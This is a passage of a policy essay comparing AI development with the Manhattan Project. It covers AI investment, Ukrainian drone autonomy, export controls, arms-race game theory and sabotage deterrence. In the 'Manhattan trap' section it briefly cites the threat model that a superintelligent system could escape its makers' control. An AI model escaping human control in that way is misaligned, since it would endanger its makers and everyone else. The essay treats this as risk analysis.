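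The effect on interest rates is less clear. The yield on ten-year government bonds has risen by about one percentage point in a year, and Baker is unsure whether AI is to blame, as many people believe. More borrowing by technology companies could push rates higher. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that all of the five companies except Microsoft spent more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. The war with Iran is also increasing military spending at a double-digit rate, which adds to the competition for money and workers.

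Nobody knows whether the investment will pay off. Slok (2026) points out in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* that telecoms investment peaked at 1.2 per cent of GDP in 2000, then collapsed and pushed the economy into a mild recession. Analysts expect the big cloud companies to spend about 3 per cent of GDP every year from 2027 to 2029.

### Ruttan's forecast, twenty years later

In 2006 Ruttan concluded that private firms could not be relied on to produce major new general-purpose technologies. A radically new technology benefits so many people, he argued, that the firm paying for the research captures little of the gain. Most such technologies had needed several decades of support before they could pay for themselves, and company managers could rarely wait even ten years for a return. Bell Laboratories and RCA had almost stopped doing basic research.

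He did not expect the Pentagon to fill the gap either. It had turned to short-term missions after the Cold War, and mergers reduced its largest contractors from fifteen to four between 1993 and 1996. He thought biotechnology would produce the most important new general-purpose technologies of the early twenty-first century, and that most other progress over the next fifty years would be incremental.

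Ruttan was wrong about how much private firms would be willing to spend. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta used the high profits from their advertising, software and shopping businesses to build ever larger data centres. According to Slok, capital spending by the big cloud companies rose from 0.3 per cent of GDP in 2019 to 1.4 per cent in 2025.

Military procurement, which Ruttan thought mattered most, had little to do with this stage. The chips that made modern neural networks practical came from the video game market. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming chips to train a network that was far better than its rivals at recognising images. Gamers' purchases had paid for the production experience that lowered the cost of these chips, as military purchases had once done for transistors.

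But Ruttan doubted that private firms would become an important source of new technologies "without substantial public support for R&D", and AI had received plenty of that support. DARPA paid for AI research for decades before AI was profitable. Military money also helped build the semiconductor industry and the internet, where AI companies later found much of their training text. Canadian public money helped keep neural-network research going when most computer scientists had lost interest in it.

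The timing also fits Ruttan's argument, since about half a century passed between DARPA's first grants and the first big commercial successes. The history of AI therefore contradicts him on who would pay for the last and most expensive stage, but not on who had to pay for the early ones. It can't show whether companies would have started AI research from nothing, because they never had to.

It is also too early to say how AI will affect productivity, which was Ruttan's real concern. He noted that Edison introduced a commercial electricity system in 1878, but electric power had no measurable effect on factory productivity until well into the twentieth century. American GDP grew at a rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and Baker credits AI with much of that. But this growth came largely from companies buying equipment and shareholders spending their gains, which is different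 from producing more with the same labour and capital.

### Drones in Ukraine

The clearest evidence of AI changing how a war is fought comes from Ukraine. Small drones there usually depend on a radio link to a human pilot, and Russia learned to jam the link. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026), an article in an American military journal, describes how the Ukrainians worked around the jamming.

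The pilot flies the drone until its camera shows the target, such as a tank, and marks the patch of the image that contains it. From then on the drone steers itself without the radio link, so jamming the link does not stop it. Its software compares each new frame with the marked one and scores every patch for how likely it is to contain the target. The drone turns towards the patch with the best score, repeating this until it hits something.

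This technique, called pixel-lock, has been available since the 1970s, but only in more expensive systems. The war created a need for a version cheap enough to put in a disposable drone. Auterion, an American startup, partnered with the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone to mass-produce drones that use it.

In an opinion essay, *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) says that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025. He also says that drones now cause 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties. Several of his figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in reporting success, but only a very large exaggeration would change the conclusion that Ukraine uses drones on an enormous scale.

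Ukraine also uses AI to choose targets. Software searches satellite images and video from drones, mobile phones and hacked security cameras, and identifies targets almost as they appear. Drone makers talk directly to soldiers at the front and release new versions within weeks. Vannevar Bush's wartime research office also linked scientists with officers in the field, but its work took months.

### The war with Iran

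The war between the United States and Iran, which began in early 2026, provides much less evidence. Ferguson argues that the United States did badly because it relied on crewed aircraft, ships and missiles costing millions of dollars each, and had few cheap drones and poor defences against Iran's. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to raise military drone production to 300,000 by 2027, which he says is roughly a twentieth of what Ukraine produces.

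He says in one place that the United States "lost a war it should have won", and in another that the result was a stalemate or a strategic victory for Iran. He also thinks that tens of thousands of AI-controlled drones a day would have changed the outcome. This is a guess, since the United States had never built or commanded such a force, and Iran would have adapted to it. But if he is even partly right, the United States went to war with little AI in its weapons, despite having the world's strongest AI industry.

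### Did either war advance frontier AI?

These wars seem to have done little to improve frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. Pixel-lock has to run on a cheap chip inside a weapon that will soon explode, while companies train frontier models in data centres that cost billions of dollars. Grossman and Goldman say that armed forces do not need the latest model, and that a good enough model, built on the right data and properly fitted into a weapon, is worth more. In one of their examples, from the Second World War, British controllers used a simple geometrical rule to direct fighters towards German bombers. When they knew the bombers' altitude, the rule raised the rate of interception to about 90 per cent.

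Most of the technology has moved from civilian life into the war in Ukraine, much as the assembly line moved from carmakers to American aircraft plants. Brauer would call these transfers spin-ins. The war has made autonomous weapons cheaper, more common and quicker to improve, which is a real technical change, but it has mostly applied AI that already existed.

Data may be an exception. Grossman and Goldman regard the shortage of good data as a basic limit on military AI, and Ferguson thinks Ukraine's battlefield recordings are among the best in the world for training it. The recordings should help a drone recognise a tank under trees, but they seem unlikely to help a general model write software or prove a theorem. A more likely spin-off is cheap navigation for civilian drones and robots, though it is too soon to know.

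### The American government steps in

The US government has become more involved in AI even though it pays for little of it. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and directed the Department of Energy to link its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers could use them to train AI models. But an executive order can't provide new funding, so the size of the programme depends on Congress and the participating companies.

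In October 2026 Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, October 2026). The choice of an intelligence official suggests the government increasingly sees AI as a security matter. The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone work together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) says it should begin operating by October 2027.

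The armed forces have to negotiate with companies that do not depend on them. In 2018 Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video, and the company decided not to renew it. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A gunmaker in eighteenth-century Birmingham could hardly have set such limits for the Board of Ordnance, because the state was by far his biggest customer.

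The government faces a similar problem with secrecy. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after the companies told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause. Groves could decide what Los Alamos published because the army owned the laboratory. The agency's position was closer to that of Szilard, who could only ask other physicists to keep quiet about fission.

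### Export controls and China

The government has had more power over the trade in chips. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the limits several times. Chinese companies got round the rules by renting computers in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

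Ferguson says that the export controls have long been a failure and that China now has a strong, self-sustaining AI industry. Other evidence suggests that China is still short of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. That compares only two sites, so it is weak evidence of each country's total capacity. But China also appears to spend less. According to Roeloffs, in *U.S. AI Spending to Reach 2% of GDP*, spending on data centres is about 0.4 per cent of China's GDP, while spending on AI is about 2 per cent of GDP in the United States.

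Chip controls work somewhat like a blockade, and they give China a reason to pay for substitutes. After 1914, when a blockade cut off its supply of Chilean saltpetre, Germany could expand synthetic ammonia production quickly because BASF already had a working plant. China also has a substitute in Huawei's chips, but they have to catch up with foreign chips that improve every year, whereas saltpetre stayed the same.

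The Chinese state supports the industry more directly than the American state does. In 2024 it set up its third national semiconductor fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on getting AI into use, and calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027. Private money also matters in China. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model surprised the AI industry in 2025.

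China's strength in drones is hard to explain if war drives this technology. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, about as many as Ukraine, and says that China leads the world in software for controlling swarms. Its companies have competed to stage light shows, some with more than 30,000 drones flying together. China has not fought a war since 1979, which Ferguson thinks leaves it badly short of battlefield data. But it built the world's largest drone industry mainly by selling to civilians.

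## Arguments for and against applying the lessons to AI

Some Americans think AI now needs a government crash programme, though neither American frontier models nor Chinese drones came out of one. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as systems at least as good as humans at every kind of thinking. This was the commission's top recommendation, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

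People who compare AI with the atomic bomb tend to treat three claims as one: that a state crash programme would speed up AI, that rivalry makes racing necessary, and that such a large technological change is likely to lead to a major war. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one could be true without the others.

### The case for a state project

The commission called for a Manhattan Project-style AGI program because it saw the United States as competing with China. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's view that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader varying from one technology to another. Two of its members were still making the case for the program to Axios (2025) in February 2025.

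Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already predicted such a project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, he expected Washington to become frightened around 2026 or 2027, and the national security agencies to get heavily involved "in one form or another". The task force President Trump announced in October might fit that loose wording, although companies still own the laboratories. Aschenbrenner's case for government control depended more on Chinese spying and the technology's military importance than on money. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he put the cost of a computing cluster 10,000 times as powerful as GPT-4's at roughly $1 trillion, and he thought companies could pay for it.

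CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, by an army general and a researcher at the Washington think tank, argues that because the army built and guarded the secret cities of the 1940s, it could now help to build data centres and power plants, protect them from spies and train people to run them. But the paper also says that AI developers already know the basic mathematics and designs, and that progress depends more on a large network of firms than on secluded scientists. If so, there is much less reason to build an isolated laboratory like Los Alamos.

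In July 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much computing a national project could buy. It assumed that the government would bring private computing together and spend as large a share of GDP as the Apollo moon programme did at its peak, or $244 billion a year for three years. It measured the result in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations:

$244 billion × 3.99 × 0.8 × (4.4 × 10¹⁰) × 8.64 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

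The factor of 3.99 accounts for three years of purchases, with chips improving by 30 per cent a year, and 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. Each dollar buys 4.4 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and uses 40 per cent of the chips' capacity. A second method, based on the chipmaker Nvidia's sales, gave about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI's final estimate was a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the trend.

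Electricity did not look like the main obstacle. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first, much as Groves did with his priority ratings.

### What could the government add?

Company spending has since overtaken this budget of $244 billion a year. Five American companies plan to spend $828 billion in 2026, more than three times as much, though some of that will go on things other than AI. In 1942, by contrast, the government replaced a programme that had spent $15 million in three years with one that spent more than a hundred times as much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, published in May 2026, argues that speeding up the production of computing power any further would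 require "dramatic economic changes".

The government could still concentrate the computing that exists. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that putting American computing under one organisation would bring progress forward by about a year, even with little other help. But customers already use much of the rest, and their demand seems to be growing much faster than the supply. Taking it over would cut off sales that help to pay for new data centres. The government could probably impose that sacrifice in a major war, just as it stopped civilian car production in 1942, but it would struggle to do so in peacetime.

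OpenAI researchers Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) have suggested, in *AI and International Security*, measuring "compute mobilization latency", the delay between a government's decision to mobilize computing and when that computing is available. Nobody has published figures for it.

Money shortens some delays more than others. xAI built its first large cluster in just over four months, a job for which 16 months would have been impressive. Bigger sites take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two years for one data centre of 1.2 gigawatts in Texas and four to five years for a larger one that Meta is building. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Developers also have to test their methods on smaller models before they risk a very large training run, and a bigger budget does little to speed up this testing.

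The supply of skilled researchers may be the tightest limit on a national AI project. More funding cannot quickly produce more of them, just as it could not quickly produce more top physicists in the 1940s. The project would have to recruit from a few companies that already pay them for similar work. It might get more from them by ending duplicated work, but it would also end the competition between the companies. Strict security could drive some researchers away. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, from special forces operators to AI researchers, warns that such a project would be hard to set up and to secure.

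A crash programme would probably speed up AI by only a year or two, whereas the Second World War may have brought the atomic bomb forward by five to fifteen years. And war might not help. Epoch AI notes that a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could cut off the supply that its estimate depends on.

### Belfield's mistaken races

Even if a crash programme would work, the United States would need a reason to start one. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI policy, argued in 2022 that well-meaning experts have repeatedly pushed their governments into races against rivals who were not competing. The Manhattan Project is one of his two main examples, since Germany had decided against a large bomb programme by mid-1942.

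The other is the "missile gap". In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg worked on the problem during those years at RAND, a research institute that advised the air force. He did not join its pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield thinks the mistake made the missile build-up happen around five years earlier.

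Belfield found similar errors elsewhere. In the mid-1950s the United States expanded its bomber fleet to more than 2,500 aircraft in response to a Soviet fleet that hardly existed. In the 1970s the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, partly because it assumed the Americans were cheating on a treaty, although President Nixon had shut down the American programme in 1969. Belfield advises AI researchers to make sure there is a race before joining it, and to be careful when governments insist on secrecy.

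China's behaviour gives his warning some support. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Neither China nor the United States has imposed secrecy on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has several times loosened its limits on selling chips to China. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that predictions of a race help to create one, because each side reacts to what the other seems to believe.

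But Belfield chose races that turned out to be mistakes, so his list cannot show how often such fears are wrong. He acknowledges that governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Soviet physicists were also already working on a hydrogen bomb when Truman's advisers were debating whether to build one. China's public statements are weak evidence too, since a government with a secret project would probably say much the same.

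Ord thinks racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew at the time, and he is right that nobody could have waited for certainty. The better criticism of the Allies is that they made so little effort to find out how far Germany had got.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts that the first country with superintelligence could defeat any rival, even a nuclear-armed one, and that governments know this. These assumptions are behind the race, but the paper argues that they make racing a bad idea.

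If an American project were about to make China defenceless, China would have a strong reason to attack it. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons it might not. China might not understand the danger, but then it would not be racing either. The project might stay hidden, which is unlikely for something that needs so much electricity and construction. Or China might think it could win the race, but then the race would be so close that neither country could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

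They add two dangers that would remain even if China did nothing. A system able to defeat every army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, a few people would have more power than the rest of their government.

To address the safety problem, Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States build up a lead and then use part of it to make the system safe. Ord's history of atomic spying suggests that this plan is optimistic. Key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough, and he expects the same from AI laboratories, even with wartime security.

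Secrecy can also hide mistakes. In 1942, the physicists designing the bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it could not, but no outsider could check their work. In 1954, scientists at Los Alamos wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion in a hydrogen bomb test, and the explosion was three times as large as they had predicted.

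Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a game. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

(Read in the usual order, the source's printed table swaps the 0 and the 2, but the values here match the source's explanation.) Each side does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is holding back or racing. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

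Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is more than one ninth, or about 11 per cent, and that much trust seems easy to reach.

But this depends on scoring falling behind at 0, which makes it only slightly worse than a race. Katzke and Futerman themselves assume that being at a rival's mercy is the worst thing that can happen to a state. If that outcome is scored at −50 instead, p must be above 86 per cent. Their argument therefore works only if inspections are very good.

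They are hopeful about those because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI. That expectation is hard to reconcile with the present industry, in which companies build frontier models for ordinary customers. Pruet and colleagues also say AI might make important discoveries inside a small data centre without anyone outside noticing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, share the hope that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

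### The sabotage argument

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They expect rivals to sabotage any country that gets close to dominating the world through AI. A rival might begin with spying and cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. In their view, every leading country is vulnerable to this, so none could safely rush to build superintelligence. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

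Saboteurs and bombers set a precedent when they stopped Germany's supply of heavy water, but that supply came from a single plant in Norway, and the countries were already at war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop a modern programme, and find it hard to imagine either the United States or China bombing a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless.

It is also unclear when a country should act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but an AI project might look much the same a month before it became dangerous as a month after. A government might therefore strike too early or never, depending on how cautious it is. Deterrence works badly if neither side knows what would make the other strike.

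### Does great technological change bring great war?

Britain industrialised during its wars with France, and the atomic bomb was developed during the Second World War. Such cases could lead people to expect a great war to accompany AI.

Two cases are very few, and large technological changes take so long that most of them will overlap with a war. Suppose great wars break out at random, once every 50 years on average, and independently of technology. If a technological change takes 50 years, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one great war begins during it. The chance that this happens for both of two such changes is 40 per cent (0.63 × 0.63).

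Other cases do not fit the link between war and technology well. Electricity, cheap steel and industrial chemistry spread through Europe and America mostly between 1870 and 1914, when there was no general European war. The First World War followed, so whether this case fits depends on when the change is taken to have ended. Computers spread during the Cold War, when the two superpowers never fought each other directly.

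The wars that affected industrial and nuclear technology began for other reasons. Britain and France had been fighting for decades before the first cotton mills, and fission did not start the Second World War. Expecting AI to cause a war therefore requires a separate argument that technology can cause one.

The best such argument is about shifts in power. Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100. Country A has an even chance of winning a war today, and fighting would cost it 10, so it can expect:

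0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

If country B is about to become far stronger, country A may soon be left with only 10. B can promise to leave A 40, but nothing would make B keep that promise once it is stronger. A therefore does better by fighting now, even though both would prefer a lasting deal.

The size of the shift matters a lot. If B's progress would leave A with 45, A should wait. Pruet and colleagues likewise argue that a country that is behind in AI has little reason to attack if the technology improves gradually, but a much stronger reason if a small lead suddenly becomes decisive. They also describe how AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. If it made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, navies would have technology by 2040 that was otherwise expected around 2130, while submarines ordered today were still in service. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall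 and colleagues cite, replies that countermeasures could defeat such detection methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argued that Germany's leaders chose war in 1914 because they expected a growing Russia to overtake Germany. Many historians disagree, but fear of Russian growth was certainly part of the discussion in Berlin.

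The nuclear age is a closer test, and the evidence from it is mostly reassuring. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the only atomic bombs and knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own, yet it did not attack. Governments have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, but none of the countries attacked had a bomb to retaliate with. In the example above, if the damage to A from war were 60 instead of 10, A could expect −10 from fighting and should wait even if B's progress will leave A with very little.

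Katzke and Futerman worry that a country might use a cyberattack or a limited strike against a rival's AI, believing this would not lead to a full war. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely for now, but they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, an AI race could make the existing dispute there more dangerous even if nobody set out to destroy a rival's AI. So AI could contribute to a great war, but the arrival of earlier technologies during wars is very little evidence that it will.

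### AI and the bomb compared

| | Atomic bomb | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finish line | A successful test in July 1945 | None that people agree on |
| Civilian uses | None for the bomb itself | Many, with paying customers |
| Secrecy | The army controlled the laboratories, but spies got in | Companies sell the models and publish some of the research |
| Proof of feasibility | Hiroshima | Each new model, though not yet for superintelligence |
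| Physical plant | Two huge sites for fissile material | Many data centres, and chips from a few suppliers |
| Ownership | Government | Mostly private companies |

Groves knew exactly what the Manhattan Project had to deliver, but nobody knows exactly what an AGI project would have to deliver. Rendall and colleagues note that some researchers think AGI has already arrived, while 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 collectively gave even odds of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have since moved much earlier, but a government running a crash programme would still have trouble knowing when to stop, or whether a rival had beaten it.

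The atomic bomb had no commercial market, so a government had to pay for all of its development before anyone knew it would work. Every other government then learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that it did. AI companies show the world what is possible every time they release a model, which makes a long monopoly less likely and lets research continue without any government's approval.

Armed forces depend on electricity, steel and computers, yet governments have mostly bought these from private suppliers and kept only the military uses secret. If AI resembles electricity, the Pentagon can do the same with it, but if a finished model is close to being a weapon, governments will want far more control. Which case applies probably depends on how much work it takes to turn a general model into something an army can use.

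The closest similarity between nuclear technology and AI is that both need enormous facilities, which makes them easier to monitor and attack. AI may not always need such facilities. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

In his own list of differences, Ord wrote in 2022 that the world was not on the brink of total war, that the new technologies were not weapons, and that companies and perhaps open academic projects would replace competing national programmes. The last point has held up best. Some AI is now part of weapons, such as Ukraine's drones, though frontier models remain general tools. Ord looks to the bomb's history for hints about dangers and strategies, but does not expect events to repeat themselves.

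He found that the bomb was a sudden leap by some measures but not others. Plutonium releases about three million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, but each additional plutonium bomb probably cost more than TNT with the same explosive power. AI might likewise advance suddenly at one task while its effect on overall military strength grows more slowly.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters as much as people assume. He argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their whole economy, which takes decades and many trained engineers. One of his examples is interchangeable parts, which the United States used more widely than its European rivals did. Katzke and Futerman cite his work with Allan Dafoe on electricity to argue that if AI improves gradually, a country can keep up militarily without having the best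 model. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told OpenAI's researchers that AI's effect on the armed forces would depend mainly on how well those forces absorbed it. These arguments are a good reason to doubt the value of a short lead, unless AI can do the work of adoption itself, which no earlier general-purpose technology could.

Pruet and colleagues think the closest parallel to AI is the early Cold War, not the Manhattan Project. Several powerful technologies arrived together then, and governments needed decades, new academic fields and a good deal of luck to adapt. OpenAI has an interest in a comparison that makes its technology look historic and calls for cooperation between governments and laboratories. The comparison still fits better than the Manhattan Project in one important way, because the Cold War was a long competition with no defined end. It fits less well on funding,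 because in the 1950s the armed forces were the main customer for many of the new technologies and could decide which ones to pay for, while companies and their customers now make most of those decisions about AI.
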